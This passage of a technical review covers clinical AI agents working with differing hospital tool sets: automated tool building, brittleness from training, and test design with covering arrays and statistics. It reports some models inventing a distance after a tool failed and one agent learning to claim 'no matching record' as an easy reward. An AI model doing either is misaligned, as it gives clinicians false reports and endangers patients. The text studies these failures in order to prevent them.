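Across all 750 cases, the agents chose the correct verdict 65.3–76.1% of the time. They gave a firm answer in 21.3–55.3% of the cases where they should have answered "indeterminate". They less often made the opposite error, answering "indeterminate" in 7.3–16.5% of the cases where a firm answer was correct. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed accuracy by only 0.7 points. Running an agent again did not reliably expose its mistakes, because it often repeated the same wrong verdict.

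Some of the reference verdicts are uncertain. Three AI systems with access to the full criteria set the verdicts, but they disagreed on 194 of the 750 cases. A majority vote settled 183 of these, and clinicians decided the other 11. When clinicians independently reviewed a sample, their verdicts matched the reference verdicts 91% of the time. The agents under test received the question but not the full criteria, so some of their firm answers may have broken a rule they had not seen.

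### Building the missing tool

An agent that can name a missing tool could also request one. Zheng and colleagues tested this idea with a method called AutoTB, short for automated tool building. At Hospital B, it would work as follows:

1. The agent compares the task with its tool list and finds no report generator for chest X-rays.
2. It submits a build request that specifies "chest" and "X-ray", because the existing generator handles the wrong images. For a missing category, the request would have to name the category, and for a missing function, both the type of tool and the function.
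3. M³Builder, a system that automates the development of medical imaging models, trains a new model and validates it.
4. If this succeeds, M³Builder adds the model to the agent's tool list.
5. The agent calls the new tool and finishes the report.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the requests alone, using 220 invented questions and no training. If the agent submitted a correct request, the researchers pretended the new tool existed and let the agent continue. Agents had the most trouble when an existing tool lacked one function. They might notice that something was missing but ask for the wrong tool.

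The researchers then created 660 scenarios from real chest X-rays and brain MRI scans by hiding tools the agent needed. This time, M³Builder trained the models. The table covers both tests and a third, in which experts rated the clinical usefulness of the results in 30 cases on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Difficulty | Correct request, invented questions | Agent started a build, real images | Execution success, real images | Average build time | Clinical usefulness |
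|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 65.4% | 98.2% | 94.5% | 12.3 minutes | 4.2 |
| Intermediate | 44.4% | 92.7% | 86.8% | 18.7 minutes | 3.6 |
| Complex | 26.2% | 78.6% | 65.4% | 29.4 minutes | 2.1 |

The invented questions covered 11 kinds of task, while the real cases covered three: outlining organs and abnormalities, diagnosis and report writing. The higher success rates with real images therefore don't mean that building a tool is easier than requesting one.

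Zheng and colleagues also analysed 100 failures. In 48%, the agent knew what it needed but set up the tool incorrectly. In 27%, the available tools lacked the required function, and in 16% outside software failed. Only 9% occurred because the agent did not recognise that it needed to build a tool. This last share seems low, because in the 660 scenarios agents failed to start a build about 67 times, at least 40% of the failures there. The 100 cases may therefore not be typical, but they show that an agent can have the right tool and still fail to operate it.

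Hospital B could have a chest X-ray tool in less than half an hour, instead of waiting months to buy one. But execution success means that the agent built the tool and completed the workflow with it, not that the medical answer was correct. In the same paper's tests on existing real cases, no system diagnosed more than 47.6% of the brain MRI scans correctly.

M³Builder's own validation also can't show that a model works on the hospital's patients. CheXagent did much worse on the RSNA images than on MIMIC-CXR, and a newly trained model could fail in the same way. To check, the hospital would need to test the model on local images with confirmed diagnoses. The hospital might also lack suitable images for training. Zheng and colleagues hid tools they already had, whereas a hospital may lack a tool because few labelled images exist for that task.

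Adding the new model to the tool list creates a further risk that the next agent will use it on another patient with no warning that it hasn't been tested locally. Before the model was built, an agent at Hospital B could correctly report that no suitable tool existed, but now the list includes one with the right name, description and inputs, so every registry check will pass.

For the patient waiting now, the agent should still say that it has no suitable tool and refer the X-ray to a radiologist. The hospital could send the request for a new model to its imaging team and keep the model off the live tool list until the team has tested it on past cases. Building a tool automatically makes more sense for a missing calculator, because a pharmacist can check a published formula against known answers in a few minutes.

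## Does skill learned with one set of tools carry over to another?

Developers have to train an agent on a particular set of tools, and part of the skill it gains may not carry over to a hospital with different ones. In the most detailed experiment so far, a model trained by trial and error coped well with new tool names. It did worse when a familiar name had a new meaning, and much worse when the tools had to run in a different order. A version trained by imitation was more fragile and almost never stopped when a task had become impossible.

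### How an agent becomes tied to one tool set

The most direct method is fine-tuning on call records. A developer collects logs of successful runs at one hospital and trains the model to imitate them by making the call that came next at each point in a log. If every log with a question about cortisol contains a call to "search_labs", the model can learn to link the two without using the tool's description, a shortcut that always works at that hospital.

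In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, including the error messages and their consequences that clean logs leave out. But it also learns whatever happens to work in that environment, such as which field of the local record usually holds a drug's name.

A prompt can make an agent dependent on one hospital's setup, even without training. Instructions and worked examples written for Hospital A may name tools that Hospital B doesn't have. This kind of dependence is the easiest to fix, because a developer can rewrite a prompt without retraining the model. Examples can also cause errors at the hospital they were written for, as when the agent at Keio University Hospital copied a creatinine clearance value from its prompt.

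### Renamed and reorganised tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by imitation and by reinforcement learning, then changed its tools. They call this setting OpenAgent. The agent had 12 tools for answering questions about places in Beijing, such as one that found a place's coordinates and one that calculated a ticket price. The researchers replaced place names and phone numbers with random strings, so the model could not answer from memory. They used 6,050 training questions and 880 test questions, which each needed one to six tool calls.

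| Change to the tools | Untrained model | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Name replaced by a synonym | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Name replaced by random characters | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Familiar name, changed meaning | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Merged tool added | 28.7% | 81.0% | 90.2% |
| Dependencies reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
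| Everything moved to medical registration | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |

For the two kinds of renaming, the changed meanings, and the merged tools, each figure is the average of three tests, each of which changed one tool. The scores cover all 880 questions, including those that never needed the changed tool, so the losses on the affected questions were larger.

Lv and colleagues use the term symbolic anchoring for a model's habit of choosing a tool by its remembered name instead of its description. The imitation-trained model showed this habit when the researchers renamed "get_adult_cost_by_name" to "get_1_adult_cost_by_name". Its accuracy fell from 82.3% to 66.9%, while that of the model trained by reinforcement learning fell by half a percentage point.

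Both versions had more trouble when a tool kept its name but did something different. In one test, "search_map_coordinates" now returned only the coordinates of the Eiffel Tower, according to its description, and a new tool did its old job. In a published example, a model called the old tool anyway and reported the result as the location of the place in the question. The same mistake could happen if "get_creatinine" returned a blood value at one hospital and a urine value at another.

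A smaller change in meaning affected only the imitation-trained model. When a tool's discount factor changed from 0.5 to 0.1, that model's accuracy fell to 68.9%, while the other version still scored 92.3%. In one run, the imitation-trained model correctly stated the new factor but then gave a price of 94 instead of 188, with the right number in brackets. A hospital could cause a similar error by reporting a laboratory value in different units.

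Each merged tool did the work of two old ones in a single call. Accuracy hardly changed, mostly because the agents kept using the old tools. The reported rate of using the merged tools was about 1% for the imitation-trained model and 4–15% for the other version.

Reversing the dependencies between tools caused the largest losses. In training, the tools led from a name to coordinates, from coordinates to a phone number, and from a phone number back to a name. In the test, each tool worked in the opposite direction, so finding coordinates from a name took two calls instead of one. The new tool descriptions included this change, but both models often acted as if the old order still applied. Hospitals could differ in the same way if one used a diagnosis to guide its search for abnormalities, while another needed the abnormalities to make the diagnosis.

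The medical test is limited evidence about hospitals because its 12 tools mirrored the originals one for one. For example, the price of a check-up replaced the price of an adult ticket. The results suggest that skill learned by reinforcement learning can carry over when the vocabulary changes, but they don't show that the model could do clinical work.

Even with the most disruptive changes, both fully trained versions outperformed the untrained model, so training on one tool set still helped with others, although much of the benefit disappeared. Lv and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a real driving-distance service instead of the simulated tool and found the same patterns.

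### Tasks that have become impossible

In another test, a needed tool returned an error and no alternative existed. The untrained model refused 12.2% of these tasks, and the imitation-trained model 0.2%. Lv and colleagues report that refusals were also limited after reinforcement learning.

The two trained versions failed in different ways. In one example, the imitation-trained model received the message "The tool is not available" and replied that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The other model said that the tool was unavailable, then told the user to assume about 10,000 metres. It refused in some other runs.

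Lv and colleagues call this problem boundary blindness, meaning that the model doesn't treat an impossible task as a reason to stop. They attribute it to the fact that every training task had a solution. The logs contained no refusals to imitate, and reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. A hospital that trained an agent only on successful runs could create the same problem.

### Training on changed examples

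Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the examples the model was trained to imitate. In some of the altered examples, a tool returned an unexpected message and the model had to correct its next call. In others, a tool failed permanently and the model had to refuse. The rest of the altered examples had reworded tool names and descriptions. Except in the last row, the table shows the change in accuracy relative to the score with unchanged tools.

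| Test | Ordinary imitation | With altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, changed meaning | −50.4% | −4.1% |
| Error message naming a replacement tool | −45.3% | −5.3% |
| Dependencies reversed | −28.0% | −9.8% |
| Impossible tasks refused | 0.2% | 99.6% |

The size of some repairs is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. For reversed dependencies, the detailed results show a relative fall of about 52% after ordinary imitation, not 28%. The figures for error messages don't match either.

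Each kind of altered example mainly fixed the problem it was meant to address. With only the refusal examples, the model refused 99.2% of impossible tasks but still lost 38.9% of its accuracy when a tool's meaning changed. With only the reworded tools, it lost 14.9% of its accuracy but refused just 2.1% of impossible tasks. A developer would therefore need examples of each difference the agent is likely to meet. The refusal test also closely resembled the refusal examples, so the high refusal rate may not hold when a tool is absent from the list.

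### An agent trained on one FHIR server

Reinforcement learning has also worked on hospital records. Knorr and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer clinicians' questions with the retrieval and Python tools described earlier. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched a physician's on 96.2% of a sample from one training run.

On 424 test questions, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 19.7% to 76.7%, even though the trained agent had at most six turns per question and the untrained one had 12. Much larger models without this training did worse, including o4-mini at 46.9% and GLM-5 at 58.7%. Before training, Qwen3-8B got only 47.2% of the questions right in at least one of five attempts, so training did more than make its occasional successes reliable.

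Knorr and colleagues tested the agent on only one server, which held the records of 100 patients, and with only one set of tools. They attribute the gain to the agent learning that server's conventions through repeated interaction, and this is the knowledge least likely to hold at another hospital.

Early in training, the agent learned to answer that no matching record existed, which was the easiest way to earn a reward. That answer was correct for about a quarter of the test questions. This habit could be risky at a hospital with different codes, where an agent that has it might give the same answer when its search had failed.

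### Trying out unfamiliar tools

An agent could also learn how to investigate new tools. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced a training method called ToolMaster. The agent first calls the available tools with sample inputs to see how they behave, then plans and carries out the task.

The model first trains on 1,500 questions by imitating runs in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, tried out the tools and corrected its own mistakes. It then trains on 800 questions by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for following the required format.

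The agents were tested on a film database and ToolHop, two tool collections that were not part of the training. ToolHop's questions need several connected tools.

| Model | Training | Film database | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 69% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary imitation | 65% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ToolMaster | 86% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 79% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary imitation | 70% | 43.7% |
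| Qwen3-8B | ToolMaster | 82% | 45.0% |

Both models scored lower on the film database after ordinary imitation training than with no training. ToolMaster improved all four scores, but the newer Qwen3-8B gained much less than the other model, and its three-point gain on the film database could be due to chance.

Trying out tools accounts for only part of the improvement. On a third benchmark, similar to the training data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.4% without training, 61.5% with both training stages but no tool trials, and 66.4% with the full method.

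### Grouping tools by function

Trial calls can also waste an agent's limited steps. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolCompass* that after ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's internal representations of tool calls clustered by application. The representation of an Amazon product search was closer to those of other Amazon calls than to that of a Spotify song search. In a new application, the agent tried unrelated tools before it found the right one.

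ToolCompass adds a second goal to the usual training, which is to make calls with the same function resemble each other. Someone first labels each training tool with a function, such as "search". The method turns each call into a vector *z* of length 1, and keeps a running average direction *μₖ* for each function *k*. The probability that a call belongs to function *k* is

*p*(*k* | *z*) = exp(*μₖ* · *z* / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*μⱼ* · *z* / *τ*),

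where *μₖ* · *z* measures how closely the two directions match, up to a maximum of 1, and *τ* controls how strongly small differences count.

Suppose there are only two functions, search and delete. If a search call has a similarity of 0.8 to the search direction and 0.2 to the delete direction, and *τ* is 0.4, the call has an 82% probability of belonging to search. Training raises this probability and moves the directions of different functions further apart. Developers discard the extra parts after training, so the finished agent needs no additional computation.

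Fang and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications. Each new-application task needed at least one tool from an application left out of training.

| Model | Further training | Familiar applications | New applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 70.8% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 56.8% |
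| Qwen3.5-4B | With ToolCompass | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | With ToolCompass | 78.2% | 70.0% |

ToolCompass raised scores on new applications by 8 to 9 points. The agent also made 4.1 unproductive calls per task instead of 12.8, and slightly more useful ones. Another method, which rewarded agents for matching a reference sequence of calls, reduced the number of calls further, but the 4B model then completed only 54.0% of the new-application tasks.

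The trained models may have done worse on the new applications because those tasks were harder, so the drop doesn't prove that training had tied them to their tools. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had no training on either group of applications in this experiment, and they also did 7 and 12 points worse on the new ones.

Fang and colleagues also tested other methods on the same tasks. With both models, ToolMaster scored only 0.7 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on new applications. Lv and colleagues' altered examples lowered the 4B model's score from 56.8% to 51.6%. Fang and colleagues had to adapt these methods to their own set-up, which may have put the methods at a disadvantage. Still, neither remedy clearly worked outside its developers' own experiments.

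In hospitals, ToolCompass seems best suited to cases where a laboratory search tool is new to the agent but does the same job as one it already knows. It needs no access to the new hospital's tools during training, but it can't make up for a function the hospital lacks.

### Trial calls on a live patient record

A trial call to a film database does no harm, but a trial call to a hospital's ordering tool could create a real medication order, which a nurse might act on before anyone cancelled it. A test message could reach a patient, and a test appointment could take up a slot that someone else needed. Even a trial search opens a real person's record and may return information the agent did not need.

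Gao and colleagues warn that an agent trained to explore may be unsafe with tools that modify data, and recommend strict safeguards or an isolated test environment. A hospital could let the agent practise on a copy of the system with invented patients, then add what it learned to the tool descriptions. On the live system, the program running the agent could block every trial call that writes to the record.

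Training an agent to make fewer unproductive calls would not remove the danger to patients. The ToolCompass agent still made about four per task, and a single wrong order could cause harm.

### A common interface

Developers could make the tools look the same at every hospital instead of teaching the agent to adapt. The agent would always use "get_lab_results", with the same inputs and output format. A small program at each hospital, called an adapter, would translate the call for the local system.

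An adapter can convert units, fix differences in names and formats, and hide differences in the order of steps. If one hospital requires organ outlines before a diagnosis, its adapter can create them automatically when the agent calls the diagnosis tool. This could help considerably, because reversed dependencies caused the largest losses in the OpenAgent tests and neither training method handled them well.

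But differences in names were among the smaller problems. Replacing a name with a synonym lowered the score of the model trained by reinforcement learning by about 1 point, while giving a familiar name a new meaning lowered it by about 23. A careless common interface could remove differences in names but introduce differences in meaning. For example, "detect_abnormalities" might call a detector for patients of all ages at one hospital and an adults-only detector at another. The agent would see the same name and might treat the tools as equivalent. To prevent this, the description would have to state the local limits, and the agent would have to read it.

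FHIR has a similar limit because it standardises interfaces but not content, as Knorr and colleagues put it. An adapter could handle these differences, but someone who knows the local records would have to write and maintain it.

An adapter can't supply a capability that a hospital lacks. If Hospital B has no tool that writes chest X-ray reports, "generate_report" has nothing to call when a patient needs one. The adapter should either leave "generate_report" off the tool list or return a clear message that the hospital doesn't offer it.

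Designers also have to choose which functions a common interface includes. If it covers only what every hospital has, an agent at a well-equipped hospital will lose access to useful tools. If it covers more, some functions will be missing at some sites, and the agent will still need to recognise when it can't finish a task.

### Small models and frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The OpenAgent model dates from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters and answered only 29% of the questions before training. It was then trained intensively on 12 simulated tools. A current frontier model is usually deployed in a hospital without any training on that hospital's tools, so it has had less opportunity to come to rely on their names. The size of the performance losses in the OpenAgent tests therefore can't be used to predict how such a model would respond to a renamed laboratory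 search tool.

The ToolMaster results also suggest that how much a remedy helps depends on the model, since Qwen3-8B gained much less than the older Qwen2.5-7B. Only the AppWorld comparison includes frontier models from 2026, and it didn't test them with renamed or reorganised versions of the same tools. Those models failed more than a third of the tasks with new applications, although a specially trained model with 9 billion parameters did better.

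The explanation for boundary blindness may apply more widely, because training only on solvable tasks gives any model little incentive to learn when to stop. Small models also matter in their own right because, as Knorr and colleagues note, privacy rules often require hospitals to run AI on their own computers, which favours smaller models that they can download and train. If a hospital fine-tunes such a model on its own call records, the OpenAgent results are a fairly direct reason for caution about moving it to another site.

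## How should an agent be tested across tool configurations?

To test an agent across tool configurations, a developer gives it the same cases with several different sets of tools and works out the correct responses separately for each set. If the results differ, the tools are the likely cause, because the patients, questions and model stay the same.

Most of the methods in the plan below come from software testing and statistics. That they also suit an agent's tools is inferred from the studies in earlier sections, none of which tested whether such a plan predicts how an agent will perform at a new hospital.

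| Step | Established practice | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tool categories and the states each can be in | Software testers do this with settings such as the operating system | Treating an agent's tools as settings |
| 2. Choose a small set of configurations | Covering arrays | How many configurations an agent needs |
| 3. Label every task in every configuration | Working out the expected result before the test | The three labels: solvable, solvable only by a fallback path, unsolvable |
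| 4. Run the same cases in all configurations, several times | Controlled comparison and repeated runs | – |
| 5. Measure completion, refusals, named gaps and harmful actions separately | Agent benchmarks use most of these measures, though rarely together | Reporting the worst configuration beside the mean |
| 6. Compare the configurations case by case | Paired statistics | – |

### Choosing the configurations

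The developer first lists the categories of tool that the tasks may need, such as laboratory searches, anomaly detectors and report generators. Three states per category are enough to start with: the site has one suitable tool, several overlapping tools, or none. When a site has no suitable tool, its tool list should sometimes include a near match, such as a detector for the wrong body region, because that kind of gap is harder for agents to detect than an empty category.

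Ten categories in three states give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations. Running 200 cases in each would take almost 12 million runs.

Software testers have the same problem with settings, and many solve it with a pairwise covering array, a list of configurations in which every combination of states for any two categories appears at least once. In an example from NIST, the US standards agency, a program with four settings of two values each has 16 possible configurations, but five well-chosen ones include every combination of values for any two settings.

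Ten tool categories form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of states, so the array must cover 405 combinations. Each configuration covers 45 of them, so at least nine configurations are necessary. Some overlap is unavoidable, so the true minimum is higher. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives it as 14.

Testing 14 configurations can miss failures that testing 59,049 would reveal. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most software failures depend on one or two conditions, and progressively fewer on three or more. It therefore describes testing pairs as insufficient and recommends covering all combinations of four to six conditions for strong assurance, though even that doesn't guarantee finding every defect. These numbers come from ordinary software and may not apply to an agent, because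 an agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next with the same tools.

A covering array also makes many tasks unsolvable, because each category is empty in about a third of the configurations. If a task needs tools from five categories and has no fallback path, it is solvable in only about (2/3)⁵ = 13% of configurations, or roughly two of the 14. That leaves few configurations in which to measure how well the agent completes it.

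The developer can correct this by adding a baseline configuration, with one suitable tool in every category, and 20 more configurations that each change one category of the baseline. Because only one category changes at a time, these also help the developer find the cause of a drop in performance. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) used both approaches in a grid game. They tested agents first with several difficulties at once, such as noisy signals and changing conditions, and then with one difficulty at a time.

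The 14 configurations from the array and the 21 others make 35. Running each of the 200 cases three times in every configuration takes 21,000 runs.

Some combinations may not exist in practice, for example if a vendor sells its report generator only with its anomaly detector. Deleting a configuration that contains such a combination could also remove other pairs that appear nowhere else in the array. Kokkala and colleagues mention a type of covering array that avoids forbidden pairs from the start. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) describe free software that generates combinatorial tests, so the developer doesn't have to build the array by hand.

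### Labelling each task in each configuration

Suppose the task is to diagnose a chest X-ray and write a report. The usual path needs a tool that diagnoses directly from the image and a report generator. The fallback path replaces the diagnosis tool with one that outlines the organs and abnormalities and another that makes a diagnosis from those outlines.

These four categories have 81 configurations. The nine in the table form a pairwise covering array.

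| | Direct diagnosis | Outlining | Diagnosis from outlines | Report generator | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | One | One | One | Solvable |
| 2 | One | Several | Several | None | Unsolvable: no report generator |
| 3 | One | None | None | Several | Solvable |
| 4 | Several | One | Several | Several | Solvable |
| 5 | Several | Several | None | One | Solvable |
| 6 | Several | None | One | None | Unsolvable: no report generator |
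| 7 | None | One | None | None | Unsolvable: no way to diagnose or report |
| 8 | None | Several | One | Several | Solvable only by the fallback path |
| 9 | None | None | Several | One | Unsolvable: no way to diagnose |

Only configuration 8 tests the fallback path, and it is in the array by chance. The fallback label depends on all four categories at once, but a pairwise array guarantees coverage only of combinations of two. Eight of the 81 configurations have this label, so the developer should add a few of them by hand.

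In configuration 9, either a direct diagnosis tool or an outlining tool would make the task solvable, so the answer key should accept either one as the agent's answer.

A program can assign most of the labels if each tool has a contract like those in Babu and Iyer's filter. The program starts with the facts in the request, adds the output of every tool whose requirements are met, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the result includes a report of the required kind, the task is solvable. The program then checks whether the tools on the usual path are available. If they aren't, the agent needs the fallback path.

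Testers of ordinary software work similarly. Kuhn and colleagues discuss formal models that determine the expected result for each set of inputs. For clinical tools, someone with medical knowledge should also check a sample of the labels. For example, a contract might say that a detector accepts chest X-rays but omit that its developers validated it only on adults, and the program would then label a newborn's case as solvable.

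The developer should set the labels before the agent runs, so that its answers can't influence them. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, did this for changes in the patient instead of the tools. Turk first specified how the treatment recommendation should change, then altered one fact in a cancer case, such as whether the tumour had the protein HER2, which some drugs target.

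Six models also received a conventional score for how well their recommendations matched those of cancer specialists. GPT-5 ranked first on that score but fourth on responding correctly to altered facts, while Grok 4.20 ranked last on the conventional score and first on responding to altered facts. Six models are too few to establish that the two rankings generally disagree, but a conventional score could not have revealed that a model gave the same recommendation whatever the patient's facts were. Similarly, a high score with one set of tools doesn't show that an agent adjusts when the tools change.

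Altered cases can also be faulty. Turk made the changes automatically, and medical reviewers judged 37 of 100 sampled cases incoherent. In some, a fact had changed in one part of the chart while other parts still implied the original. Removing a tool can create a similar contradiction if the agent's instructions or the other tools' descriptions still mention it, so the developer should search both for every tool that a configuration leaves out.

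### Running the same cases

When an agent is tested across tool configurations, only the tools should change. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) similarly changed only the software that connects a model to its tools, comparing two versions of it. They kept the model, task, instructions, tool list and step limit the same, and began every run with a new conversation and a restored copy of the records. If the records weren't restored, an order left over from one run could look like a duplicate in the next.

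The step limit has to allow the longest acceptable path. A limit that suits the usual path may stop an agent halfway through the fallback path, and the result would then reflect the limit more than the agent's ability.

The developer should save the full tool definitions with the results, because a list of names isn't enough to reproduce a configuration. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same 212 cases with full tool documentation, with parts of it missing, and with none. Without documentation, GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 64.9% to 62.4% and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 62.0% to 56.9%. Both models are now old, but the comparison illustrates that two sites with the same tools can get different results if one has poorer descriptions.

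Each case needs several runs, and the score depends on how they are combined. Tang and Wang ran each case three times and reported the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)³ if a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*. An agent with *p* = 2/3 scores 96% on this measure, but the probability that all three of its attempts succeed, *p*³, is 30%.

The first figure is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep the best one. In a hospital, an agent usually acts once for each patient, so the single-run rate of 67% is more relevant, and the 30% shows how rarely the agent succeeds on all three. The gap can be large in real tests too, as it was for the best model on PhysicianBench.

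### What to measure

Tests should measure separately how often an agent finishes solvable tasks and how often it stops at unsolvable ones, because overall accuracy mixes these two skills and can be high for an agent that always refuses. The X-ray task is unsolvable in four of the nine configurations above, so such an agent would be right 44% of the time. If a task were unsolvable in 12 of 14 configurations, the same agent would be right 86% of the time.

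| Measure | Counted over | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Solvable tasks, with a separate figure for those that need a fallback path | Delivered the correct result and made every required change to the record |
| Unnecessary refusal | Solvable tasks | Said that it could not do the task |
| Correct refusal | Unsolvable tasks | Stopped instead of delivering a substitute |
| Gap named | Unsolvable tasks | Correctly named the missing capability |
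| Harmful action | All tasks | Made a forbidden change to the record, or presented a finding that no suitable tool had produced |

The "gap named" measure should include all unsolvable tasks, even those where the agent didn't stop. Otherwise an agent that stopped on only one of 100 unsolvable tasks, and named the missing tool in that one, would score 100%.

A test should report partial progress separately from task completion, because one can rise while the other falls. On Tang and Wang's administrative tasks, their new software raised GPT-5.4's score for intermediate steps from 54% to 63%, but the probability that it finished a task within three attempts fell from 27% to 11%.

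The developer should report all these measures for each configuration. Suppose an agent completes 95% of solvable tasks in two configurations and 50% in a third. The mean is 80%, but at a hospital with the third set of tools, the agent would fail half of the solvable tasks. The mean also depends on which configurations the developer chose. A covering array includes rare combinations as often as common ones, so its mean doesn't estimate performance at a typical hospital.

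### Checking the scoring program

A mistake in the scoring program could look like a difference between configurations. Tang and Wang tested their scoring by damaging the logs of runs on purpose. Their benchmark contains 342 tasks from three sets, including PhysicianBench and MedCTA, and scores how an agent worked on seven measures. The measures include whether it completed the required actions, used evidence about the right patient, verified its changes and stayed within its authority.

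The researchers took logs that didn't contain a particular failure, inserted that failure into each, and left the final answer unchanged. For example, they removed the check an agent had made after changing a record. They then looked at which of the seven scores fell most.

For each of the seven kinds of failure, the score meant to detect it fell the most on average. In individual logs, the largest fall identified the right failure 75.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. The scoring was less accurate for two kinds of failure that it often confused. It correctly identified evidence that didn't fit the patient or the decision in 46% of logs, and breaches of the rules of conduct in 51%. A low score on either could therefore lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

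MedHarnessBench kept the tool list the same in each comparison, so it can't show how an agent copes with a different list. But a developer can apply the same kind of check to the measures in the table above.

| Change to the log of a correct run | What should happen to the measures |
|---|---|
| Hospital A: replace the finished report with a refusal | Completion falls and unnecessary refusal rises |
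| Hospital B: say that the anomaly detector is missing, instead of the report generator | Only "gap named" falls |
| Hospital B: replace the refusal with a report from the CT generator | Correct refusal and "gap named" fall, and harmful action rises |
| Any site: add a second copy of a medication order | Harmful action rises |

If the second change also lowered the correct refusal rate, the scoring program would be mixing up stopping with explaining why.

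### Deciding whether a difference is real

Suppose a developer tests an agent on 200 cases with tool set A and again with tool set B, and every case can be solved with either set. The agent completes 140 cases with A and 120 with B.

| | Completed with B | Not completed with B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with A | 110 | 30 |
| Not completed with A | 10 | 50 |

With B, the agent lost 30 cases and gained 10, a net drop of 20 cases, or 10 percentage points. If *b* is the number lost, *c* the number gained and *n* the number of cases, an approximate 95% interval for the drop is

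(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The measured drop is 10 points, and the data are compatible with a true drop of about 4 to 16 points. If the developer had used a separate set of 200 cases for each configuration and got the same totals, the interval would run from about 1 to 19 points. Using the same cases gives a more precise estimate because it removes the variation that comes from some patients being difficult with any tools.

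The totals alone don't determine the interval. If the agent had lost 80 cases and gained 60, the net drop would still be 10 points, but the interval would run from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 21.5. The developer should also read the lost cases, because 30 scattered failures need a different fix from 30 that all involve newborns.

Running 200 cases five times gives 1,000 results but at most 200 independent comparisons, and fewer if several cases come from the same patient. The developer can first average the runs of each case, then calculate the interval by resampling. To resample, the developer draws patients at random from the test, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the drop. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated drops form the interval.

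Testing for harmful actions takes many more runs because they are rare. If an agent causes no harm in 100 independent runs, its true rate of harm could still be about 3%, since an agent with that rate would complete 100 runs without harm about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 independent runs with no harmful actions.

Comparing many configurations produces false alarms. Among 34 comparisons with a baseline, one or two would appear to show a clear difference by chance, even if the tools had no effect. The configuration with the lowest score is especially likely to look worse than it is. If an agent's true completion rate were 90% in each of 14 configurations, and each were tested on 100 cases, the lowest observed rate would typically be about 85%. Before acting on the lowest score, the developer should test that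 configuration again with new cases.

Small samples can also change which model appears best. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game, GPT-5.2 won 40% of games on the medium grid and GPT-5 mini won 22%. On the largest grid, GPT-5 mini led by 30% to 26%. With 50 games per grid, that lead is only two games, which is too small to conclude that the ranking really reversed.

### MedToolFault

The most developed clinical test of this kind is *MedToolFault*, though it varies how tools fail, not which tools a site has. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds the test from public tasks in a simulated record system. The main test has 255 tasks in 88 groups, each from one patient, and 60 of the tasks require a change to the record. The paper reports 127,861 scored runs across all its experiments, but these reuse a much smaller set of tasks and patients.

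The benchmark has six classes of fault. The last column gives the number of runs with each fault for every combination of model and recovery method.

| Fault | What happens | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | The system rejects a search by "patient" and expects "subject" | 152 |
| Temporary error | The service fails but may work on another attempt | 255 |
| Stale evidence | The tool returns an outdated result | 71 |
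| Wrong patient | The results include another patient's data | 104 |
| Conflicting source | A preliminary result contradicts the authoritative record | 104 |
| Unclear write | The system doesn't say whether it saved an order | 120 |

The system saves the order in half of the unclear writes. The agent receives the same message whether or not the order was saved, so neither always retrying nor never retrying is safe.

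Before the agent started, Zhan and colleagues decided which runs would contain a fault, and they counted those runs even if the agent never reached the faulty tool. Otherwise, runs in which the agent gave up early would have been left out of the results.

After each run, a separate program inspected the record instead of relying on the agent's account. A run counted as a safe success only if the answer was correct, the record contained every required change, and the agent had made no forbidden changes. On tasks that a model had completed when there was no fault, it failed in 32.2–67.8% of the runs with a fault, depending on the model.

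### MedGuard

Zhan and colleagues also tested a remedy, a program called MedGuard that sits between the agent and its tools. It repeats failed searches, corrects search terms that the system's documentation shows to be wrong, and checks that results belong to the right patient and come from the authoritative record. For an unclear write, it works as follows:

1. Before sending an order, MedGuard looks for equivalent orders already in the record.
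2. If the reply doesn't make clear whether the system saved the order, it looks again.
3. If exactly one new equivalent order has appeared, it treats the order as saved.
4. If none has appeared, it sends the order once more.
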